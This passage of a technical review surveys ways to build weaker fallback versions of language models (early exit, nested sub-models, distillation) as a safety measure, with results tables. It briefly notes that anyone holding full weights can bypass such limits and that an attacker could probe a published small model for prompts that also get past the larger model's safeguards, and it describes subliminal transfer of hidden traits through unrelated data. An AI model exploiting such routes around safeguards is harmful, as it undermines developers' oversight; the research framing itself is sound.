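A threshold can seriously damage a model, but a developer can't control how much. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increased one model's correct answers from 12 to 34, but another's only from 10 to 11. The damage also occurs wherever the readout gives a wrong answer with high confidence, which has no particular connection to hazardous skills.

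A fixed exit does cap ability, because every token runs only the first $E$ layers, which amounts to deleting all the later ones. It uses no confidence check, and no token needs keys and values from the skipped layers. However, most models work very badly this way unless they were trained for it. When Kaplan made every token leave Qwen2.5-0.5B at layer 12, even with a trained readout, perplexity was 178, compared with 1.70 for the full model. The text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens, as each bad token became part of the input for the next. Retraining the readout on such broken text lowered perplexity to 16, but the text still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens. He mentions later, unpublished measurements in which exiting at half depth lowered quality by only about one rating point, so the collapse may not be universal.

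Elhoushi and colleagues train the model itself to answer early. During training they skip layers at random, later ones more often, and add up the prediction errors at every depth:

$$J = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \, J_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(g(x_\ell),\, Y\big).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$, $g$ applies the output matrix, $Y$ is the correct text, $J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual prediction error, and the weights $w_\ell$ are larger for later layers. This training must be done beforehand, and it took 52 billion tokens for Llama-2-13B and 419 billion for Llama-3-8B. The table shows scores at full and half depth, before and after this training. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

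| Model and test | Full depth, before | Half depth, before | Full depth, after | Half depth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 55.2% | 49.2% | 53.7% | 52.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 66.2% | 4.4% | 66.3% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 66.5% | 27.6% | 60.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 65.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 14.8% |

Even without exit training, Llama-2-13B stopped at half depth kept 80% of its above-chance score on MMLU, but only 7% of its TriviaQA score. A fixed exit can therefore leave a model almost unable to state facts that it can still pick from a list. Layer removal has the same problem, which makes it a doubtful way to remove hazardous knowledge. Exit training helped, but half-depth models still answered few questions in their own words. It also lowered the full Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score from 54.2% to 45.0%. Results were much better on a single narrow task.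 With exit training, a 24-layer model trained to turn requests into structured commands got 77% exactly right at layer 12, compared with none without it.

Newer models seem less suited to early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) used a stopping rule that could compare each layer's token scores with the final layer's in advance, which no real system can do. When they allowed a loss of about five points on MMLU, Llama-2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers and Llama-3-8B only 0.18%. They applied the output matrix directly, with no trained readout, so these figures are little guide to how many layers a model with trained readouts could skip. With trained exit layers, Shen and Zou estimated that ideal stopping could make Llama-3.2-1B up to 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K with a 6% drop in accuracy. Wei and colleagues also found that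 larger models were better suited to early exit, and that mixture-of-experts designs and instruction training made it harder.

For a given amount of computation, a fixed exit probably weakens a model more than an adaptive one. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that, in models that run the same layers repeatedly, letting the number of repetitions vary by token gave higher accuracy on GSM8K than fixing it, at every average depth. An engineer would therefore prefer the adaptive exit, but a developer who wants a predictable limit on ability still needs the fixed one.

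### When fewer layers give better answers

Stopping early can also improve answers. If a prompt contains examples with wrong labels, a model may copy the mistakes. Halawi and colleagues found that this copying happens mainly in the later layers, so accuracy peaks at a middle layer and then falls.

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used early exiting to protect models from misleading prompts. They tested four Llama models on eight classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. They made prompts for these tasks misleading by shuffling the labels of the examples. A fifth model, T5-Large, answered questions about passages, some of which contained a plausible wrong answer instead of the right one.

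Their method uses a confidence threshold with two changes. The Llama models can't exit before layer 16 of 32, because earlier layers were often confident in wrong answers. And if no layer reaches the threshold, the model discards the examples or passage and answers the bare question at full depth. To set the threshold, they measure how much worse the answer is with the supplied material than without it:

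$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with the material}) - \ell(\text{full model's answer without it}),$$

where $\ell$ is the error. They then choose a threshold that keeps the average of $\ell_c$ below a set tolerance.

On most of the classification tasks, exiting early beat running the full model on wrongly labelled examples across a wide range of thresholds. Wynn and colleagues plot these gains but give no overall figure. At some of these thresholds, the model lost at most 5% of the accuracy gained from correct examples. In the passage task, the model discarded 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. Compared with an earlier way of setting the threshold, the method ran 53% fewer layers on average in the classification tasks and up to 81.8% fewer in the passage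 task.

The guarantee covers the average over helpful and misleading prompts together, so misleading prompts alone can still do more harm than the tolerance allows. The tasks also had short answers, and the method may work less well on long ones. But the results show that running fewer layers doesn't lower every score, so a developer can't measure a variant's capability simply by how many layers it runs.

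### Who controls the exit

A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce a fixed exit, because users receive only the text. If it has done the exit training and testing beforehand, it can serve several strengths from one copy of the weights, or move all users to a shallower exit as soon as an incident occurs. The tests have to cover safety as well as ability. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found that two models that skip layers token by token gave far more harmful responses than the full model (discussed in a later section).

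Anyone who has the full weights, including someone who stole them, can run every layer. LayerSkip lets whoever runs the model choose the exit layer, so publishing the full weights with a recommended exit would not limit anyone. To publish a variant that stops at layer 16, the developer would have to leave layers 17 to 32 out of the file.

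## Smaller models nested inside a larger one

A model with a fixed early exit contains a smaller model made of its first layers. Nesting extends this idea to the width of the layers. The developer trains the model so that it still works with only some of its neurons, attention heads or layers. The developer can then switch between several sizes or extract one as a separate model. The sizes share weights, so each contains all the smaller ones.

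### How one set of weights holds several models

MatFormer, which Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues published in 2024, nests the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer. The neurons have a fixed order, and each size uses the first $m$ of them. With $a_i(x)$ for how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the running vector $x$, and $w_i$ for the direction that the neuron adds, the feed-forward part at size $m$ computes

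$$\mathrm{FeedForward}_m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, w_i.$$

A model with 16,384 neurons per layer might have sizes that stop after 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 neurons. Cutting an ordinary model this way would work badly, because its useful neurons could be anywhere in the order. The developer therefore trains all the sizes together. If $\ell_s(\theta)$ is the prediction error of size $s$ with the shared weights $\theta$, and $\omega_s$ is the importance that the developer gives that size, training minimizes the weighted average

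$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_s \omega_s\, \ell_s(\theta)}{\sum_s \omega_s}.$$

The first neuron belongs to every size, so it affects every term in the sum, while the last neuron affects only the term for the largest size. Training therefore tends to put the most widely useful functions in the early neurons. The developer can then cut the model down to any of the trained sizes without further training.

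MatFormer removes feed-forward neurons but doesn't shrink attention, so a layer loses a smaller share of its weights than of its neurons. With a running vector of 4,096 numbers, attention uses four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 67 million weights. A feed-forward part with 16,384 neurons, each with 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, has about 134 million. Halving the neurons leaves two thirds of the layer's 201 million weights. Keeping an eighth of the neurons leaves 42%, and removing all of them would leave a third. To shrink the layer further, a developer has to narrow the running vector as well. Halving the vector, the heads and the neurons halves both dimensions of every matrix, which leaves a quarter of the weights.

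*ShellElastic* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to image recognition. Slimmable networks (2018) trained one image network to work at several widths, and Once-for-All (2020) also varied depth, filter size and image resolution. Google has since used nesting in Gemma 3n, a released language model that runs on users' own devices. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a MatFormer-style model that can load some of its weights only when it needs them.

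### What the smaller sizes cost the largest

Training the sizes together can make the largest one worse than it would have been alone, partly because some of its weights get trained less often. In MatFormer, removing neurons changes the running vector, so later layers receive different inputs at each size and the developer has to run the model separately for each one. To save computation, MatFormer trains only one randomly chosen size at each step. With five sizes, the weights that only the largest one uses get trained on about a fifth of the steps.

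Jin and colleagues' own design, ShellElastic, trains every size at every step. It divides the running vector into a core and several shells. In their main test, the vector has 1,024 numbers, with 512 in the core and 128 in each of four shells. The core reads only from itself, and each shell reads only from itself, the core and the shells before it, so adding a shell never changes what the smaller sizes compute. One run through the full model produces the exact running vectors of all five sizes, and each size then needs only its own output matrix.

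This restriction removes some connections. ShellElastic keeps 42 of the 64 blocks when a matrix is divided into an equal 8-by-8 grid. To measure how much worse the largest size performs, Jin and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model that had about the same number of weights and was trained for the same number of steps. The table shows their results, converted to perplexity on held-out web text.

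| Weights in the largest size | Trained alone | ShellElastic | MatFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 million | 24.3 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| 906 million | 17.6 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| 1.69 billion | 15.9 | 16.4 | 17.1 |

ShellElastic's largest size has a perplexity 3% to 6% higher than the same size of model trained alone. On 13 standard tests, it averaged 0.1 or 0.2 points lower at the first two scales and 1.6 points lower at the third, where Jin and colleagues had the resources for only one run. But training all five sizes separately would take five times as many steps.

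The smaller sizes seem to cause less than half of this loss. In one variation, Jin and colleagues added a small network that learned how much weight to give each size. Within 50 steps all the weight had moved to the largest size, so the run was almost the same as training that size alone. This lowered its perplexity only from 25.5 to 25.2, still well above 24.3. The missing connections probably account for most of the rest.

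The training schedule matters more. When Jin and colleagues trained one random size per step, as MatFormer does, the perplexity of ShellElastic's largest size rose to 28.1. So MatFormer's worse results in the table may come mostly from its schedule. Jin and colleagues also tried training the smaller sizes to imitate the largest, which lowered the smallest size's perplexity by up to 3% but slightly raised the largest size's.

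A developer who wants some much weaker variants may also have to accept a somewhat worse full model. ShellElastic's smallest size has 42% as many weights as its largest. StairFormer, a similar design that Trost and colleagues published in 2026, uses groups of equal width, so its smallest size has only about 11% as many as its largest. At equal numbers of weights, Jin and colleagues found that StairFormer's perplexity was 6% to 9% higher than ShellElastic's. The two designs also differ in other ways, but when Jin and colleagues moved the extra width from the core to a shell in their own design, the first size to include that shell got worse.

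Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) applies nesting to a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights, trained on text, images, video and audio. During the original training, Baidu repeatedly sampled smaller versions of the model, varying the number of layers, the number of experts and how many experts each token used. Each update trained the sampled version and the full model together. Baidu reports that a version with 35.8% of the weights, using 53.7% as many per token, performs nearly as well as the full model. Cutting only the number of experts per token, to a quarter of the original number, made text generation over 15% faster with a minor loss of accuracy.

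That last change leaves every expert in memory, so an operator could undo it at any time. But Baidu nested the sizes during pre-training, and it presents the smaller versions as starting points for the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. So a developer who wanted smaller assistants from such a model might still have to train each size separately to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

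### Nesting a finished reasoning model

Developers can nest smaller models inside one that has already been trained. Taghibakhshi and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, started with Nemotron Nano V2, a 12-billion-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Besides attention, it uses Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. From this model they made a family with 12, 9 and 6 billion weights.

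They first ranked the parts using 1,024 calibration samples. Neurons that responded more strongly ranked higher. To rank the layers, they removed them one at a time and measured how much the model's final token scores changed. With $z$ for the full model's scores and $z_{-j}$ for the scores without layer $j$, the importance of the layer is

$$s_j = \frac{\sum (z - z_{-j})^2}{\sum z^2},$$

where the sums run over the calibration data. A layer that hardly affects the scores is among the first to go.

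A ranking doesn't determine how many layers, heads and neurons to keep at each size, so Taghibakhshi and colleagues trained small networks alongside the model to choose these numbers. The networks, called routers, take the target size as input and output the number of parts to keep, with a penalty for missing the target. These routers choose a shape for the whole model, whereas the routers in mixture-of-experts models choose experts for each token.

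The original 12-billion-weight model served as a fixed teacher during training. Each training example went to one of the three sizes, which learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. The first stage used about 65 billion tokens in passages of 8,192 tokens. The second used about 45 billion in passages of 49,152, because training on long chains of reasoning requires long texts. After training, extracting one of the sizes only requires deleting the parts it doesn't use.

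The table compares the family with the original model and with a 9-billion-weight model that Nvidia had separately pruned and distilled from the original. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | 12B, original | 12B, nested | 9B, separate | 9B, nested | 6B, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.9% | 83.4% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 77.6% |
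| AIME 2025 | 72.5% | 75.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 68.1% |
| GPQA | 65.3% | 63.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.6% | 68.0% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5% | 76.2% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 66.7% |
| Average | 77.4% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 70.6% |

The nested 9-billion-weight model performs as well on average as the separate one. The comparison includes no separate 6-billion-weight model, so it can't show how much nesting reduced performance at that size.

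The smallest model lost less ability in mathematics than in science. It kept 90% of the nested 12-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2025, but only 75% of its above-chance score on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. The pruned models described earlier, by contrast, usually lost more multi-step reasoning than knowledge. Training on reasoning text probably explains much of the difference, since the second training stage alone raised the smallest model's AIME 2025 score from 56.9% to 68.1%. The abilities a smaller model keeps therefore depend on how the developer trains it as well as on which parts the developer removes.

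The largest model changed too, losing about two points on GPQA and MMLU-Pro and gaining three on AIME 2025, though its average stayed the same. With the second stage's examples split equally among the three sizes, the largest model scored only 72.3% on AIME 2025. Taghibakhshi and colleagues corrected this by giving the largest model half of the examples and the smallest a fifth. A developer who adopts the nested family has to either test its full-size member as a new model or keep the original and use only the smaller sizes.

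The whole procedure took 110 billion tokens. Taghibakhshi and colleagues estimate that making the two smaller models separately would have taken 750 billion, nearly seven times as many, but 480 billion of those would have gone on trial runs to find good shapes for the models. The final training alone would have taken the other 270 billion, about two and a half times as many as nesting used. The saving would grow with the number of sizes if adding one to the nested run takes as little extra training as they expect.

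### Cheaper ways to add smaller sizes

Instead of removing neurons or layers, one can simplify the weight matrices themselves. A matrix $W$ that turns $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs into $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs is approximately a sum of simple pieces,

$$W_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\, a_i.$$

The row $a_i$ combines the inputs into a single number, which scales the output direction $b_i$, a column. The number of pieces, $r$, is called the rank. Dropping the last pieces gives a smaller model whose layers still accept and produce vectors of the same length, so they fit into an existing transformer.

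Each piece takes $d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}$ numbers to store. For one of the 4,096-by-16,384 matrices in the earlier example, that is 20,480 numbers per piece, compared with 67 million for the whole matrix. The simplified version is smaller only if it has fewer than about 3,277 pieces. With 1,024 pieces, it takes up 31% of the original space.

A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the pieces in order of importance, but dropping some of them without further training usually works badly. Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) showed this with a small image classifier in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Sub-Space Networks for Large Language Models*. After they trained it only at its highest rank, it got 87% of images right at that rank but averaged 48% at the lower ranks they tested. They then trained the highest rank and one random lower rank at every step,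 and accuracy was 88% at the highest rank and averaged 79% at the lower ones. It also averaged 81% at ranks not used in training, so a developer may be able to choose sizes between the trained ones.

Low ranks make larger errors, which could dominate the training. Rauba and van der Schaar therefore let the training adjust the importance of each rank. The error $\mathcal{L}_k$ at rank $k$ enters the total as

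$$e^{-s_k}\,\mathcal{L}_k + s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is a number that the model learns. For a given error, this expression is smallest when $e^{-s_k} = 1/\mathcal{L}_k$, so a rank with twice the error gets half the weight. The added $s_k$ stops the model from lowering the total by setting all the weights to zero.

The researchers then applied the method to the feed-forward parts of four small language models, including Pythia-2.8B, and fine-tuned them. Pythia learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is unrelated. Halving the computation lowered its accuracy by 5 percentage points. That is a good result for a single classification task, but it doesn't show whether a general assistant would keep as much of its performance.

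FlexRank, by Zaccone and colleagues, also cuts ordered pieces, but can keep a different number in each layer. It calculates the pieces from about a thousand calibration samples to preserve each layer's outputs on real text, not just its weights. It then removes pieces from one layer at a time and measures the damage. Testing every combination would be impossible in a large model, so Zaccone and colleagues assume that the damage from different layers adds up. An efficient search can then find a good series of models, each containing all the smaller ones. Finally, distillation trains one randomly chosen size per step.

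The assumption about damage is crude, because changes in one layer affect what later layers receive. Zaccone and colleagues checked it on a four-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits, with ten possible ranks per layer. They trained all 10,000 combinations separately, and FlexRank's sizes matched the best of them. In another small experiment, training only the nested sizes worked better than training every possible sub-network, because training them all makes too many models compete for the same weights. Neither experiment shows that the assumption holds for a language model with dozens of layers.

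Nesting can even work without training. LADDER, which Cuadrado Ávila, Gollini Navarrete and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning*, introduced, produces a series of pruned models in which every weight missing from one is also missing from all the smaller ones. It repeats the following steps:

1. For each weight matrix, use SparseGPT to propose deleting a further small fraction of the remaining weights.
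2. Try each proposal separately and measure how much it raises perplexity on the calibration text.
3. Divide the increase by the number of weights deleted, and carry out only the proposal with the lowest result.

Suppose deleting one million weights from one matrix raises perplexity by 0.2, and deleting three million from another raises it by 0.3. The second deletion does less damage per weight, so LADDER makes it and then measures everything again. The method uses only 128 calibration sequences. In one test, producing the whole series, from 10% to 90% of weights deleted, took 333 rounds, compared with 327 for the 90% version alone.

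LADDER, the pruning method of Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues, beats its competitors most clearly when at least 70% of a model's weights are removed, but models pruned that heavily hardly work. At 70%, Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 76 with LADDER and 267 with one competing method, compared with 13 for the full model. At 90%, it was 6,850 with LADDER. With lighter pruning, which is more likely to leave a usable fallback, LADDER did about as well as its competitors or slightly worse. The largest model Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues tested had only 1.3 billion weights, and the procedure takes longer on larger ones.

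The series also isn't fully nested. Because SparseGPT adjusts the weights it keeps, two sizes can have different values for the same weight, and the developer has to store them separately. With Wanda, the developer would need only one copy of the model and a list of deletions for each size, but SparseGPT did much better in Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues' tests. An optional round of distillation removes the need for separate copies by training one set of weights to work with all the lists. It also improves the models, but the procedure then requires training.

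The preparation costs therefore differ widely:

| Method | When the developer prepares the sizes | What the preparation takes |
|---|---|---|
| MatFormer | During the original training | Training that alternates between sizes |
| ShellElastic | During the original training | About the computation of training the largest size alone |
| ERNIE 5.0 | During the original training | Training sampled smaller versions along with the full model |
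| Nemotron Elastic | After training | 110 billion tokens of distillation |
| Nested Subspace Networks | After training | Decomposition, then fine-tuning on the intended task |
| FlexRank | After training | About 1,000 calibration samples, a search and a distillation run |
| LADDER | After training | 128 calibration sequences and 333 search rounds, with optional distillation |

### Use as a safety measure

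As with a fixed early exit, a company that hosts a nested model can move every user to a weaker version immediately, without keeping several models in memory. The three Nemotron sizes together take up 24 GB, compared with 42 GB for the original 12-billion-weight model and the separate 9-billion-weight one together. But the company has to prepare and test the sizes in advance, because starting a 110-billion-token training run after discovering a dangerous capability would do little to help immediately.

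A smaller nested model may not be weak enough. The smallest Nemotron is half the size of the full model but kept 91% of the full model's average score, and the middle one kept 98%. If the full model can give expert help with a weapon, a model that scores a few points lower may also be able to. A developer who wants a real reduction in capability would need to include much smaller sizes from the start and test them on hazardous tasks.

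Nesting also gives the developer little control over which abilities the smaller models lose. The joint loss only measures how well each size predicts the training text, whether the subject is virology or cooking. Whatever is useful across much of that text tends to go into the part that all sizes share. Hazardous skills that depend on general ability should get weaker in the smaller sizes, along with every harmless skill that depends on it. Rare facts might disappear sooner, which would fit the smallest Nemotron's larger score drops on GPQA, though one science test is weak evidence. Larger sizes are also stronger only on average. On 71% of held-out tokens, at least one of ShellElastic's smaller sizes gave the correct token a higher probability than the largest did.

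The smaller sizes may also handle harmful requests differently. Taghibakhshi and colleagues tested mathematics, science, code and general knowledge, but not whether each size still refuses such requests. The distillation might preserve refusals if its training text contains enough of them.

If a developer publishes the full weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model at every size, just as they could use any exit layer. A later section covers published models whose stronger tiers require a secret key. To release only a weaker version, the developer has to extract it and keep the remaining weights private.

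Even then, the published version would share its weights with the model the company still hosts. The overlap is especially close in ShellElastic, because the smaller model's running vectors are exact copies of part of the larger one's. An attacker could study the small model to look for prompts that also get past the large model's safeguards. None of these experiments tested whether that would work, but a developer could avoid the risk by publishing a model with separate weights.

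## Training a smaller model to imitate the larger one

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) to imitate the full model (the teacher). This is retraining in the ordinary sense, but it leaves the teacher unchanged, and training the student can take far less computation than training a model of the same size from scratch. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the training budget stays below a threshold that depends on the student's size. A developer who wants a weaker version of a finished model already has the teacher, and probably isn't planning a training run long enough to exceed that threshold.

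### What the student learns to match

At each point in a text, the teacher gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$. The developer turns these scores into probabilities with an adjustable temperature $\tau$:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

The student's scores give probabilities $q_v$ in the same way, and training minimizes the divergence between the two,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tau^2 \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

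which is zero only when they match. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the smaller updates that a high temperature would otherwise produce.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 2, so the higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the unlikely tokens. If a student got the first score right but swapped the other two, its loss would be 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2.

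A developer can also have the teacher write text and train the student to predict it. The student then sees only the chosen token at each position, not the probabilities of the alternatives. This takes more text to convey the same information, but it works when the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities or when the two models use different token lists. In a third method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position. This corrects the student's own mistakes, but it requires generating new text throughout training.

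*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) cites work in which students copied the teacher's wrong answers, and other work in which ordinary distillation trained the student poorly because the teacher was too much larger. A developer who wants a weaker model may not mind a poorly trained student, but can't control which abilities it fails to learn.

### Starting from a cut-down teacher

The student can start as a pruned copy of the teacher instead of with random weights. The developer removes layers, neurons or attention heads, then distils the full model into what remains. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies this method to a Polish language model, training the student only on the teacher's final probabilities, not its internal vectors. It reports that Nvidia's Minitron method needs less than 3% of the original training data to produce models two to four times smaller, and that these score up to 16% higher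 on MMLU than models of the same size trained from scratch.

Even a small percentage of a huge training run is a lot of text. Training the half-depth Llama described earlier took about 94 billion tokens, and the model still reasoned poorly.

A student trained for one narrow task needs much less. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) distils Qwen3-32B into a smaller model that sorts financial headlines into 35 types of event. The teacher wrote out its reasoning for 500,000 synthetic headlines and then labelled them, which produced about 2.6 billion tokens of training text. The paper alternates between pruning and distilling, removing a fixed share of the original size each time. At 16% of the teacher's size, the student still did the task reasonably well.

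### Boomerang distillation

A distillation run normally produces one student, and each further size takes another run. Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, found a way to get many sizes from a single run:

1. Divide the teacher's layers into consecutive blocks. Copy the first layer of each block into the student, along with the embeddings and the output matrix.
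2. Train the student on ordinary text so that each of its layers does the work of a whole block.
3. Replace any student layer with the teacher's original block to get a larger model, with no further training.

The training in the second step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_{\cos} \sum_i \big(1 - \cos(s_i, t_i)\big),$$

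where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual error in predicting the text, $s_i$ is the running vector after the student's layer $i$, and $t_i$ is the teacher's running vector at the end of block $i$. The last term keeps the two aligned, so that the next layer receives much the same input whether the student's layer or the teacher's block comes before it.

For example, a seven-layer teacher could be divided into the blocks 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7, with a four-layer student copied from layers 1, 3, 5 and 7. Starting from the last block, the developer replaces the student's last layer with the teacher's layer 7, which leaves the size unchanged. Restoring layers 5 and 6 then gives a five-layer model, restoring 3 and 4 gives a six-layer one, and restoring 1 and 2 gives back the teacher.

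In the main experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed every other layer of Qwen3-4B-Base but kept the last, which reduced the model from 4.4 to 2.7 billion weights by their count. They trained this student on 2.1 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Student training runs took 12 to 72 hours on four graphics cards, depending on the model. As they restored blocks, scores rose smoothly from the student's level to the teacher's on ten multiple-choice tests, and somewhat less smoothly on three tests that required writing an answer. The method also worked on larger Qwen3 models, Llama-3.2-3B and several Pythia models, which researchers use for experiments.

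Kangaslahti and colleagues then distilled the intermediate sizes of three of these models separately, with the same loss and amount of text. For Qwen and Llama, the models made by restoring blocks did about as well as the separate ones at small sizes and better at large sizes. For Pythia-2.8B, the separate models did better at every size. They suspect that the Pile is worse than the text Qwen and Llama originally learned from, so more training on it makes these models forget. Pythia originally learned from the Pile. The advantage of restoring blocks at large sizes may therefore reflect the choice of training text, and a developer who still has the original text might not see it. Training one student also took 14.5 to 19 times less computation than distilling every intermediate size, a saving that doesn't depend on the choice of text.

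The restored models also did much better than Qwen models that only had layers removed. Without restoration, the Qwen models got almost every written answer wrong after losing a few layers. With Pythia-2.8B, though, just removing layers worked about as well.

Several things can make the method fail:

- When the student started from random weights, putting the teacher's blocks back gave almost no improvement.
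- The student has to be reasonably capable itself. After only 0.5 billion tokens of training it wasn't, and most of the intermediate models were no better.
- Each student layer has to resemble the block it replaces. In Llama-3.2-3B the first two layers do very different things, so merging them spoiled the alignment of nearly all the later ones. Keeping both and restoring blocks from the front fixed this.
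- The running vector has to keep its width. Minitron models with a narrowed vector can't take the teacher's layers back.

The alignment term mattered less than these. Without it, the intermediate models were less stable, especially near the smallest and largest sizes, but the method still worked.

This is one of the cheaper ways for a developer to get fallbacks of several strengths. The strengths are fairly predictable, and the weakest fallback is weak. The 5.6-billion-weight student of Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than Qwen3-4B-Base, an ordinary smaller model, so a company that already has a smaller model would get more ability per weight by using it. Kangaslahti and colleagues worked with models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and they recommend further instruction and safety training before use. That could mean a separate round of training for each size, which would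 reduce the saving. Each restored block is an exact copy of the teacher's, so it also brings back whatever the teacher stored there.

### What the training text passes on

A student's abilities depend heavily on the text it trains on. Ghita and colleagues trained student models only on financial text, and the models' scores on general-knowledge tests collapsed well before their ability to sort headlines did. Training on narrow text might therefore be a simple way to get a model that does one job and little else.

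However, the form of the training mattered as much as the subject. When the students learned only to match the teacher's probabilities for the labels, they lost even more general knowledge than pruning had removed. When they also learned from the teacher's written reasoning about the headlines, with the labels and reasoning weighted equally in the loss, they recovered some of the lost knowledge. The training probably restored access to knowledge that was still in the remaining weights, since reasoning about financial headlines is unlikely to have taught the students much of what general-knowledge tests cover. The same seemed to happen with the repaired Llama that recovered its MMLU score.

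The teacher's probabilities can also convey facts that the training data leaves out. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a small network on points randomly labeled with one of three classes. Since the labels followed no rule, the network could only memorize them. They then trained a student of the same design on 60% of the points and tested it on the rest. The student got about 50% right when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, compared with about 30%, no better than guessing, when it learned from the labels.

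A second experiment used a one-layer transformer and addition modulo 113. The teacher had memorized 3,830 sums without learning the general rule. At temperature 10, a student trained on a large enough share of these sums also answered the rest of the 3,830 correctly, though they were not in its training data. On sums outside the teacher's training set, it did no better than the teacher. Given enough of the teacher's probabilities, the student had in effect copied the teacher's whole function. At temperature 0.1, where almost all the probability is on a single answer, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher.

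The networks Behrens and Zdeborová studied were tiny, and the facts missing from the student's training data were of the same kind as the facts in it. A student trained on text about cookery has much less information from which to infer missing facts about viruses. But if a developer removes some virology from the training text and keeps closely related biology, the situation is more like the one in their study.

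### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the teacher's original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy tended to name owls. The preference didn't pass to students that came from a different model.

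Their explanation relies on the shared starting point. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has slightly different weights, $\theta + \Delta$. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference in small steps of size $\eta$, each step changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap of this step with $\Delta$ is

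$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so imitating the teacher on any text at all never moves the student away from it. If the teacher's weights differ because of a love of owls, a step towards them tends to bring some of that along. Two models with unrelated weights come with no such guarantee.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love an animal shifts its running vector in a fairly constant direction, and that training on the numbers shifted the student's vector in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) made the transfer 1.3 to 1.9 times as strong by adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student. This also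 suggests that the signal depends on accidental features of the weights.

Other researchers, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), doubted that the effect was robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attributed it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices of low rank. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% without that prompt.

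LoRA can't fully explain the transfer, though, because it also occurs when all weights are trained. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found this when the teacher's trait came from a vector added inside it rather than from a prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a model of 160 million weights.

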